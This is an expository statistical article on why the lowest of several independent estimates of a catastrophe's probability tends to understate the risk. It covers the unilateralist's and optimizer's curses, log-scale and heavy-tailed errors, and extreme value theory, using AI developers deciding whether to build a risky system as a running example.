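# Order-of-magnitude and heavy-tailed errors in estimates of catastrophe probability

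## Why does the lowest of several risk estimates tend to be too low?

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced AI system, can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Errors of this size matter most when several people or organisations estimate the same risk and any one of them can go ahead alone, because the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to act. That estimate tends to be below the true probability, by an amount that depends on the number of estimators and the size of their errors. The subject draws on decision analysis, the study of choice under uncertainty, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many draws.

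Suppose that five companies could each build the same powerful AI system. Each estimates the probability that the project will end in catastrophe, and will build if its estimate is below 1%. The correct figure is 10%, so nobody should build. Four companies estimate 4%, 9%, 15% and 30% and hold back, but the fifth estimates 0.7% and goes ahead. Under this rule, the lowest estimate determines whether the system gets built. The company that made it need not be reckless or less skilled than the others, because among enough honest estimates of the same number, some will be far too low by chance.

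Real developers also have reasons other than a low risk estimate to go ahead with a dangerous project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", yet his company builds advanced AI systems. The same paper attributes Elon Musk's part in the AI race to his belief that it would happen even without him.

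### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set rivalry and self-interest aside and asked what error does by itself. In their model N actors consider the same initiative, whose true value to everyone is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor sees V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the result is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, the initiative is harmful, and one actor wrongly goes ahead with probability

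p = 1 − F(−V).

That actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, a harmful step happens too often, because whoever most overestimates its value decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the step's true value is −1 and the errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. They put the chance of wrongful action above 50% at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9% for four and 57.8% for five. With ten actors, the chance is 82%.

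No individual in the model is biased, since errors are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. Adding actors makes the average judgment more accurate, but it makes the most optimistic judgment worse, and the most optimistic actor is the one who acts. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), includes a short proof that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look worthwhile. If every actor leans towards pessimism, P starts lower but still grows with N, as long as some errors are large enough to cause a mistake.

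Their clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people there could have released rabbits, but almost none lived in the wild. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the curse does overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly show the world would have been better off with less unilateral action, since mavericks and whistleblowers brought about much progress. They suggest that people may have deferred too much to authority in the past, and that the curse partly corrected for this. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics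 but argues that institutions already absorb many such mistakes. For example, a chemist who is too hopeful about a new molecule can safely pass it on, because years of drug testing exist to catch the side effects. He makes an exception for rare disasters, where data are scarce and conclusions depend heavily on the choice of model, so different actors reach very different views and the curse has a stronger effect. The historical defence is also weakest for these disasters, because past experiments were mostly survivable and so provide little evidence about irreversible steps.

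### Selection without any bias

A single person who compares several options has a similar problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an option chosen because its estimate is best tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero, with independent, normally distributed estimates that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their table, which gives an expected disappointment of 1.03 standard deviations for four options and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives a figure of around two for thirty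 options. The disappointment grows slowly because each additional estimate is less likely to beat the best so far.

In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and so overpay. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, but the actors are judging the common good rather than their own gain.

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as in a sense the worst case, because real differences between options make the best one easier to identify. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, according to a correction to their paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007; the original printed 0.22). Several estimates of one risk share a single true value, so they differ only because of error, and the figures for equal options apply in full with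 the sign reversed. The lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the truth.

All of this assumes independent errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equal options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always coincide, the chance falls to 50%, and picking the higher estimate adds no exaggeration. The same is true of ten risk analysts who all rely on the same faulty model. Their lowest figure will be close to their highest, but they may share a large error that comparing their figures cannot reveal.

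### Why probabilities need another scale

The errors considered so far add to the true value or subtract from it. For small probabilities, such errors easily produce impossible estimates. If the true probability is 1% and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 37% of the estimates are negative.

Estimates of small risks also differ by factors. If one analyst puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a hundred thousand, they differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, but their figures for the expected number of deaths differ a hundredfold. Estimates differ this much partly because many of them are products of several probabilities. Someone who multiplies three conditional probabilities, each half what it should be, gets a result that is too low by a factor of eight.

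A more convenient unit is the decade, a factor of ten. The log error of an estimate is its error in decades:

log error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ true probability).

If the true probability is 10%, an estimate of 0.1% has a log error of −2, meaning it is two orders of magnitude too low. Its understatement factor, which is the true probability divided by the estimate, is 100. For a true probability of 10%, the measures compare as follows.

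| Estimate | Error in percentage points | Understatement factor | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5% | −5 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 1% | −9 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.1% | −9.9 | 100 | −2 |
| 0.001% | −9.999 | 10,000 | −4 |

In percentage points the last row is barely worse than the third, and the harmless 20% looks worse than either.

Measuring error in decades (factors of ten) of probability fails when probabilities are high. One decade above 10% is already 100%, the maximum. For probabilities near one half or above, the usual remedy is to use the log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. Raising the odds by one decade takes 10% to about 53%, and a second decade takes it to 92%. Log odds also separate a 99% chance of disaster from a 99.9% chance, whose logarithms are almost equal even though the chance of escape differs by a factor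 of ten. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so decades of probability work well enough for the lowest estimate, which is usually small.

The result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose ten people independently estimate a risk whose true probability is 10%, and none of them adjusts their estimate to allow for the selection. Suppose first that their errors are additive and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates is then on average 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points below the truth, at about 5.4%. This understates the risk by a factor of less than two, which would change few decisions.

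If the errors are instead lognormal, meaning that their logs are normally distributed, and the standard deviation is one decade, the lowest estimate typically lies about 1.54 decades below 10%, at 10% × 10^−1.54, or about 0.3%. It therefore understates the risk by a factor of about 35. The result is practically the same in log odds.

The two kinds of error differ even more at the companies' limit of 1%. Under additive errors, an estimate must fall three standard deviations below the truth to pass, and the chance that any of ten does so is about 1.3%. Under errors with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, it must fall only one standard deviation below, and the chance that at least one of ten developers goes ahead is 82%, even if they are just as honest as in the first case. This is the case V = −1 in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, with value now measured as the distance between the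 risk and the limit in factors of ten.

### What "true probability" can mean

Every figure above measures error against a true probability, which raises the question of what that is for an event that happens at most once. A coin can be tossed many times to estimate its chance of landing heads, but the first attempt to build a new kind of AI system has no such series of trials behind it. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues for using probabilities for such events. It also describes the objection that a 45% chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 seems to come out of nowhere, whereas anyone can draw a hundred balls from an urn and count them.

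In a passage quoted in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), the statistician David Spiegelhalter argues that a numerical probability is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances it does not even estimate an underlying true quantity. He still thinks it is useful to act as if probabilities existed. Costa (2026) objects to the "as if" in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*. In Costa's reading, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world.

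The argument about the lowest estimate does not need an objective property of that kind. Smith and Winkler take "true values" to be what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. They note that some decision analysts still disliked the word "true". Tani, for example, preferred "authentic probabilities" in 1978, because the number still depends on what the decision maker knows. For a catastrophe, the definition also has to keep the evidence fixed while the analysis improves. Otherwise, someone with an unlimited budget for telescopes could find out whether a given asteroid will hit the Earth, and the probability would become nearly 0 or 1. The true probability is therefore the one that the best use of all available evidence would give.

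That standard is strict, because the best use of the evidence would include the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert who calculates a risk gives the probability of the event assuming the argument is sound.

Nobody can look up the resulting number, and careful people with the same evidence may still reach quite different answers. This makes the standard less precise, but still usable for identifying bad estimates. If the best analysis leaves a range from 5% to 20%, an estimate of 0.1% is 50 to 200 times too low. Decision makers can't simply decline to use such numbers, because when a choice is unavoidable, rough expert judgement is all they have. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials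 to draw on either.

Experience corrects these estimates very slowly. Suppose one developer put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, another put it at 10%, and the project went ahead without one. The first had given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second 90%, so the result favours the lower estimate by only 1.11 to 1. A catastrophe would have favoured the higher estimate by 100 to 1.

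## How far below the truth does the lowest estimate fall when errors are lognormal?

When errors are lognormal, the lowest estimate is the true probability divided by a power of ten. The exponent is the spread of the errors, in decades, multiplied by the largest of N draws from a bell curve. To derive this, let R be the true probability and s the standard deviation of the log errors. Each estimator's log error is s × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so

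estimate = R × 10^(s × Z).

Whoever has the most negative Z gives the lowest estimate. For example, three analysts who assess a true risk of 10% with log errors of +0.4, −0.2 and −1.1 will report 25%, 6.3% and 0.8%. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the lowest of N draws tends to lie as far below zero as the highest lies above it. If M is the highest of N standard normal draws, the lowest estimate therefore has the same distribution as

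R ÷ 10^(s × M),

and its understatement factor is 10^(s × M).

This assumes that every estimator is as likely to be too low as too high, that their errors are independent and have the same spread, and that nobody adjusts for the selection. It also assumes that the bell curve holds far from its centre. If very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the lowest estimate falls further below the truth.

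When the true risk is 10% and lognormal errors have a spread of one decade, 16% of the estimates exceed 100%. If the errors are instead normal in log odds, no estimate can exceed 100%, and the lowest of ten is typically 0.32% rather than 0.29%.

### The largest of N errors

For small groups, simple geometry gives the average of M. Two standard normal draws lie 2/√π, or about 1.13, apart on average, so the higher one averages half that distance above zero, or about 0.56. With three draws, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so it averages 3/√π. The highest draw averages half that, 1.5/√π, or about 0.85.

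Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact expressions for the average of M for up to five draws and notes that there appears to be no known closed formula for general N. Larger groups need numerical integration, which Cook (2026) uses in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* to find the average distance between the lowest and highest draws. Half of that distance is the average of M, which is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.04 for thirty and 2.51 for a hundred.

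Textbooks often use the upper bound √(2 ln N) instead, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on sequential decision problems, includes a short proof of this bound. For any positive number d, e^(d × M) is at most the sum of e^(d × Z) over all N draws, because M is one of those draws. Each term in that sum averages e^(d²/2), so e^(d × M) averages at most N × e^(d²/2).

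The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms then gives

d × (average of M) ≤ ln N + d²/2.

Dividing by d and choosing d = √(2 ln N) makes the right-hand side √(2 ln N). The proof does not require independence, so the bound also covers estimators who share some of their errors. For independent draws, the same paper cites a lower bound that also grows with √(ln N). For ten draws, the lower bound is 1.03 and the upper bound is 2.15.

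The upper bound is a poor approximation for groups of realistic size. The essayist Gwern compared it with simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* and called it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". For three draws it gives 1.48, but the correct average is 0.85; for a hundred it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51. This error matters more here than in most applications because M is an exponent. With ten estimators and a spread of one decade, the bound gives an understatement factor of 140 instead of 35.

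Larger groups close the gap very slowly. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the next term in the formula, which should be subtracted from √(2 ln N):

(ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) ÷ √(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577.

This comes to 0.52 for ten draws and still 0.48 for a hundred. Even with the correction, the formula gives 1.63 for ten draws, somewhat too high. Cook's page has a better approximation for quick calculations. It puts the average of M at the point with a share (N − 0.375) ÷ (N + 0.25) of the bell curve below it. This is within 0.03 of the correct value for three, ten and a hundred draws.

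### Why spread matters more than numbers

When the standard deviation is half a decade, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. That factor rises to 10 at one decade and 100 at two. The table shows the factor by which the lowest estimate typically falls below the truth, calculated as 10^(s × average of M).

| Estimators | Average of M | Spread of 0.5 decades | Spread of 1 decade | Spread of 2 decades |
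|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 7 | 49 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 | 15 | 210 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 11 | 110 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 | 320 | 100,000 |

Doubling the spread squares the factor by which the lowest estimate falls below the truth. With ten estimators, increasing the spread from one decade to two raises the factor from 35 to 1,200. At a spread of one decade, it would take nearly 600 estimators to reach 1,200. This is because the factor's exponent is proportional to the spread but grows only about as fast as the square root of ln N, where N is the number of estimators.

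The number of estimators still matters. When the spread is one decade, the lowest of a hundred estimates is too low by a factor about nine times larger than the lowest of ten. But with a spread of half a decade, the lowest of a hundred is too low by a factor of only 18, a smaller error than ten estimators produce with a spread of one decade. Anyone predicting how wrong the lowest estimate will be should therefore first find out how accurate such estimates usually are, and then how many people are making them.

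Individual groups vary widely around these typical values. The chance that all N draws fall below a given value is again the chance that a single draw does, raised to the power N. The median of M is the value at which this chance equals one half. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* uses this median to approximate the average, and for three draws it gives 0.82, while the actual average is 0.85.

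With ten estimators and a spread of one decade, the lowest estimate is too low by a median factor of 32, and half of all groups have a factor between 13 and 80. The factor is below 4.4 in one group out of twenty and above 370 in another one out of twenty. The rare groups with very large factors raise the arithmetic average to about 108. The table's figure of 35 therefore describes an ordinary group, and someone who faces many such decisions will see a much higher average.

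### The chance that someone accepts the risk

A developer who has to decide whether to build cares less about the exact size of the lowest estimate than about which side of the acceptance limit it falls on. If L is the limit, the true risk exceeds it by

g = log₁₀(R ÷ L)

decades. An estimator wrongly accepts the risk if their log error is below −g. A single estimator avoids this with probability Φ(g ÷ s), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. The formula of Bostrom and colleagues then gives the chance that at least one accepts the risk:

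P = 1 − Φ(g ÷ s)^N.

For a true risk of 10% and a limit of 1%, g is 1, and the chances are as follows.

| Estimators | Spread of 0.5 decades | Spread of 1 decade | Spread of 2 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 7% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 97% |
| 30 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the errors are normally distributed in log odds instead of log probability, the chance that the lowest of ten estimates is at least ten times too low falls slightly, from 82% to 80% when the standard deviation is one decade (a factor of ten) and from 21% to 17% when it is half a decade.

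The formula also gives the size of risk that the group is as likely to stop as to let through. With a spread of one decade, that risk is 13 times the limit for five estimators and 32 times the limit for ten.

A stricter limit cuts the chance that someone accepts the risk by a much larger factor when estimates have a small spread. Suppose the limit for the same 10% risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. With ten estimators and a spread of half a decade, the chance drops from 21% to 0.03%. With a spread of one decade, it drops only from 82% to 21%.

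Real groups also mix careful and careless estimators. If nine out of ten have a spread of half a decade and the tenth has a spread of two decades, the chance that someone accepts the 10% risk when the limit is 1% is 44%, about double the figure for ten careful estimators. The careless one alone would accept it 31% of the time. A group's average accuracy can be misleading when the decision depends on the lowest estimate, because the least accurate member is the most likely to supply it.

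### Unbiased on which scale?

So far, "unbiased" has meant that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which statisticians call median-unbiased. The word more often means mean-unbiased, which is when the arithmetic mean of the estimates equals the true value on average. The two meanings are equivalent when errors are additive and normally distributed, but they differ greatly when errors multiply the true value.

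Suppose the true risk is 1% and every estimator is wrong by a factor of ten. If half say 0.1% and half say 10%, the group is median-unbiased, but its arithmetic average is about 5%, five times the true risk. For the arithmetic average to be unbiased, ten people must say 0.1% for each person who says 10%, which means ten out of eleven understate the risk tenfold.

For lognormal errors centred on the truth, the arithmetic average is too high by a factor of

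10^(1.151 × s²),

where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. At a spread of one decade, this factor is about 14. If the estimates are instead right on arithmetic average, the whole distribution has to move down by the same factor. The typical estimate is then 14 times too low before anyone selects the lowest, and about seven out of eight estimators are below the truth. The lowest of ten is typically 14 × 35, or about 490, times too low.

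The shift depends on the square of the spread, so the choice of scale matters little for small errors but a great deal for large ones. The shift is a factor of 1.9 when the spread is half a decade and about 40,000 when it is two decades.

The factor of 14 applies only to small risks, because no estimate can exceed 100%. If the true risk is 10%, more than half of the arithmetic average would have to come from estimates above that limit. If the true risk is one in ten thousand, such estimates contribute only about 0.2% of the average, so the calculation holds almost exactly. With mean-unbiased errors and a spread of one decade, the typical estimate of that smaller risk would be about one in 140,000, and the lowest of ten would be about one in five million.

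Jensen's inequality also explains this gap, since ten to the power of an error is a convex function. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use the inequality to explain the optimizer's curse in randomised experiments. They distinguish how far the estimate exceeds the true value of the chosen option from how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. This distinction disappears when all the estimates are of one risk, because there is only one true value.

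In an experiment of that kind, random assignment makes the measured averages mean-unbiased. There is no comparable reason to expect an expert's judgement of a catastrophe to be unbiased on a particular scale, and it may not be unbiased on any. Median-unbiasedness is the more convenient assumption, because half the estimates remain too low whether they are written as probabilities, odds or logarithms. It is also more cautious here, because the understatement factors in the table are too small if estimates of small risks are instead right on arithmetic average.

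### Errors that all estimators share

Estimators often share part of their error. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which several valuations of an oil field all depend on a single estimate of how much oil it holds.

The usual way to model this splits each log error into a common part C and an individual part Z, both standard normal:

log error = s × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Z).

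Here ρ is the correlation between any two estimators' log errors. The total spread is still s, but C is the same for every estimator, so only the individual part of the error affects who gives the lowest estimate. Picking the lowest estimate therefore typically contributes a factor of 10^(s × √(1 − ρ) × M) to the understatement.

With ten estimators, a spread of one decade and a correlation of 0.5, the lowest estimate falls below the truth by a factor of about 12, instead of 35 when errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is about 3. Negative correlation increases the factor, but only slightly in a group of ten. Ten estimators can't all err in opposite directions, and the lowest correlation that every pair can share is −1/9, which raises the factor from 35 to 42.

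Correlation between errors reduces the selection effect but doesn't make any individual estimate more accurate. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.71 decades, a factor of about five. There is a one in six chance that the shared error lowers every estimate by more than this factor, and the lowest of ten is then typically more than 60 times too low.

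Adding estimators doesn't remove the variance that comes from their shared error. *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima* (2018) shows that for equally correlated normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the largest error approaches ρ, the variance of the shared part, as the group grows. With independent errors, it would approach zero.

Shared error also makes the estimates look more accurate than they are when compared with each other. By Cook's figures, the highest of ten independent estimates with a spread of one decade is on average about 3.1 decades above the lowest. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap is only 2.2 decades. An observer who judged accuracy from that gap would infer a spread of 0.71 decades. That figure covers the individual errors but omits the shared error, which is equally large at this correlation.

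Shared error also changes the chance that a dangerous project goes ahead. Suppose the true risk is 10%, the limit is 1%, and ten estimators make errors with a spread of one decade. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimator accepts the risk is 82%, and the chance that all ten do is about one in a hundred million. With a correlation of 0.5, the first chance falls to 54%, but the second rises to about one in two hundred. When all ten accept the risk, their agreement looks like strong evidence that the project is safe.

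## What changes when very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows?

A bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. If log errors are normal with a standard deviation of one decade (a factor of ten), one estimate in 740 is at least three decades too low, and only one in 3.5 million is at least five decades too low. Distributions with heavier tails but the same standard deviation produce far more errors of that size. Under a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, about one estimate in 2,400 is at least five decades too low. Under Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tails fall only as a power of the distance from the centre, about one in 600 is.

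Laplace and Student-t distributions can both arise from ordinary bell curves when estimators differ in accuracy. Suppose each person's log errors are normal, but the spread varies from person to person and nobody knows whose is large. The pooled log errors then have heavier tails than a bell curve. They follow a Laplace distribution if the variances are exponentially distributed, and a Student-t distribution if the inverses of the variances follow a gamma distribution.

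A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, as the lognormal's does. Fat-tailed distributions are a stronger case, in which the chance of exceeding a value x falls only as a power of x, roughly as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. Exceeding a value ten times larger is a thousand times less likely if the index is 3, but only ten times less likely if it is 1.

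### The three limits for the largest of many draws

The lowest estimate has the largest understatement factor, so the theory of maxima applies to it. As before, the largest of N independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)^N, where F(x) is the probability for a single draw. For any fixed x below the maximum possible value, this shrinks to zero as N grows, so a useful limit requires shifting and rescaling the largest draw. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns numbers a_N > 0 and b_N for which

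F(a_N × x + b_N)^N → G(x) as N grows.

If such numbers exist and the limit G is not concentrated on a single value, G must have one of three forms, apart from a further shift and rescaling.

| Limit | G(x) | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) for all x | Tails that fall faster than any power, such as normal, exponential and lognormal |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | Fat tails with index α |
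| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α) for x < 0 | Distributions with a maximum value, approached as a power of the distance to it |

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett described the three forms in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) compares the result to the central limit theorem, under which the average of many draws tends towards a normal distribution if their variance is finite. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Limit Theory of Competing Risks under Power Normalization*, combine the three forms into one formula,

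G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

which is Fréchet for positive ξ, Weibull for negative ξ and Gumbel in the limit as ξ approaches zero. In the Fréchet case, ξ is 1/α.

Two short calculations show where the main forms come from. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, start with a draw that exceeds x with probability e^(−x). For large N,

(1 − e^(−x))^N ≈ exp(−N × e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln N))).

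This is the Gumbel form shifted by ln N. The largest draw therefore lies near ln N, and its spread around that point is the same for every large N. If a draw instead exceeds x with probability x^(−α), the same approximation gives exp(−N × x^(−α)). Substituting x = N^(1/α) × z gives exp(−z^(−α)), the Fréchet form. In this case, the largest draw and its spread both grow in proportion to N^(1/α).

Only heavy-tailed distributions have a Fréchet limit, but some heavy-tailed distributions have a Gumbel limit instead, according to the summary of the theory in *How fast extinction occurs in bisexual populations with size-depending mating dynamics?* (2025). The lognormal is one of these, according to *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* (2019). A formula in *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long Range Dependence* (2025) explains why. If a distribution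 has a Gumbel limit, its excesses above a high threshold u are roughly exponential, and their typical size becomes negligible compared with u as u grows. For a fat tail, the typical excess stays proportional to u. The lognormal's typical excess grows without limit, but more slowly than u.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (Rojo and Ott, 2010) points out that the theorem cannot classify any distribution that takes its maximum value with positive probability. An agency that reports every risk below one in a million as "one in a million" would produce such a distribution, because many of its log errors would equal the largest possible understatement.

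Even where a limit exists, convergence can be extremely slow. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the limiting forms are very hard to see in simulations and experiments. For ten or a hundred estimators, calculating exactly from F(x)^N is therefore more reliable than using the limiting formula. The limits are more useful for predicting how quickly the lowest estimate gets worse as more estimates are added.

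### The same errors on different scales

The same set of estimates can have different limits depending on whether the error is measured in decades or as a factor. Suppose log errors follow a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of s decades. An estimate is more than x decades too low with probability

½ × e^(−√2 × x ÷ s).

Substituting log₁₀ k for x gives the probability of an understatement factor above k:

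½ × k^(−α), with α = 0.614 ÷ s.

The error has an exponential tail when measured in decades and a fat tail when measured as an understatement factor. Rojo and Ott use the same relation for tails that are only approximately exponential. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on generative models, applies it in reverse, taking logarithms of fat-tailed data so that a standard method can handle them.

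When log errors follow a Laplace distribution, the same estimates have three different extreme-value limits, depending on the quantity measured. The largest log error on the low side has a Gumbel limit, the largest understatement factor has a Fréchet limit, and the lowest estimated probability has a Weibull limit because it cannot fall below zero.

If the spread is one decade, the tail index of the understatement factor is 0.61, and one estimate in N understates the probability by a factor of more than (N/2)^1.63. This threshold becomes 42 times larger when N increases tenfold. If the spread is half a decade, the index is 1.23 and the same increase in N makes the threshold about 6.5 times larger.

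If the index is 1 or less, the average understatement factor is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls such power laws extremely heavy-tailed. For Laplace log errors, the average becomes infinite once the spread reaches 0.61 decades. The running average of recorded understatement factors would then never settle, because a new factor would occasionally exceed all the earlier ones combined. Medians and other quantiles remain finite, so they describe the lowest estimate better than an average does.

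Spreading exposure across several independent losses does not help when their average is infinite. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, reports a result by Chen and colleagues on losses that follow an exact power law with an index of 1 or less. Holding a small share in each of several such losses is worse than holding a single one of the same total size, because any large loss is big enough to dominate the total, and holding several shares gives more chances for one to occur.

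If log errors are normal, the understatement factor is lognormal. Its average is finite, and its maximum has a Gumbel limit even though the distribution is heavy-tailed. The largest factor among N estimates grows roughly as 10^(s × √(2 ln N)), where s is the spread of the log errors in decades. This is slower than any power of N. At realistic sizes, though, the lognormal tail is hard to distinguish from a power law. With a spread of one decade, the chance of exceeding a given factor falls at first much as it would under a power law, with an index of about 1.0 near a factor of 100 that rises to only 2.7 near a factor of a million.

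Log errors that are themselves fat-tailed make the understatement factor more extreme than any power law. With Student-t log errors, 3 degrees of freedom and a spread of one decade, a large factor k occurs with a probability of about

0.21 ÷ (log₁₀ k)³.

An estimate that is ten million times too low is then only 36% rarer than one that is a million times too low, compared with 76% if the errors are Laplace. For even larger errors, another factor of ten barely changes the probability. The average understatement factor is infinite, however small the spread of the errors.

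No shifting and rescaling gives the largest of these factors a limit. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) makes this point about the log-Pareto distribution, which results from exponentiating a fat-tailed variable. Hu and colleagues describe an extension of the theorem that replaces the linear rescaling with a power. For a positive maximum M, it looks for numbers α_N and β_N such that

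α_N × M^(β_N)

has a stable distribution as N grows. Pantcheva showed in 1985 that this allows six types of limit, and Mohan and Ravi showed in 1993 that it covers a wider class of distributions than the original theorem.

If log errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the largest error factor has a log-Fréchet limit, exp(−(ln x)^(−α)) for x above 1, with α = 3. The largest log error grows as the cube root of N, so the largest factor must be raised to a power that shrinks as N^(−1/3) to reach this limit. Errors measured in decades don't need this transformation, because the largest log error has an ordinary Fréchet limit with index 3.

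### Ten estimators and a thousand estimates

A fair comparison of the three distributions needs a common standard. One choice is to give each a standard deviation of one decade and find the error that one estimate in N exceeds on the low side. For Laplace errors this is ln(N/2) ÷ √2 decades. For Student-t errors it is the value of x that solves

½ − (x ÷ (1 + x²) + arctan x) ÷ π = 1 ÷ N,

which is close to the cube root of 0.21 × N when N is large. The table gives the error in decades, with the understatement factor in brackets.

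| N | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 (19) | 1.1 (14) | 0.9 (9) |
| 30 | 1.8 (68) | 1.9 (82) | 1.6 (43) |
| 100 | 2.3 (210) | 2.8 (580) | 2.6 (420) |
| 1,000 | 3.1 (1,200) | 4.4 (25,000) | 5.9 (790,000) |

The errors in the table are somewhat smaller than the average error of the lowest estimate. For ten normal log errors, that average is 1.54 decades, compared with 1.3 in the table. In about two groups in three, the lowest estimate has a larger error than the table shows.

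With ten estimates, the typical largest error is greater under the bell curve than under the Laplace or Student-t distribution. All three have a standard deviation of one decade, and in the heavier-tailed two, a few huge errors contribute so much to it that the rest must be smaller. About 38% of normal log errors are within half a decade of zero, compared with 51% for Laplace and 55% for Student-t errors. The typical largest error becomes greater under Laplace than under normal errors at about 20 estimates, and under Student-t errors at about 55. Going from a hundred estimates to a thousand multiplies the typical largest error, expressed as a factor, by 6 under normal errors, 42 under Laplace errors and 1,900 under Student-t errors.

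The comparison changes if the three distributions share the same typical error. Suppose half of all estimates are within a factor of 4.7 of the truth in each case, as they are for normal log errors with a spread of one decade. One estimate in ten then understates the probability by a factor of more than 19 for normal errors, 37 for Laplace errors and 28 for Student-t errors. The normal distribution no longer gives the largest factor, but the largest is only about twice as big. One estimate in a thousand understates the probability by a factor of more than 1,200 for normal errors, about 1.1 million for Laplace errors and about a billion for Student-t errors.

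An analyst who knows only the typical size of the errors should therefore worry more about fat tails than one who has reliably measured their standard deviation. The standard deviation is hard to measure, though, because a small sample may contain no very large errors.

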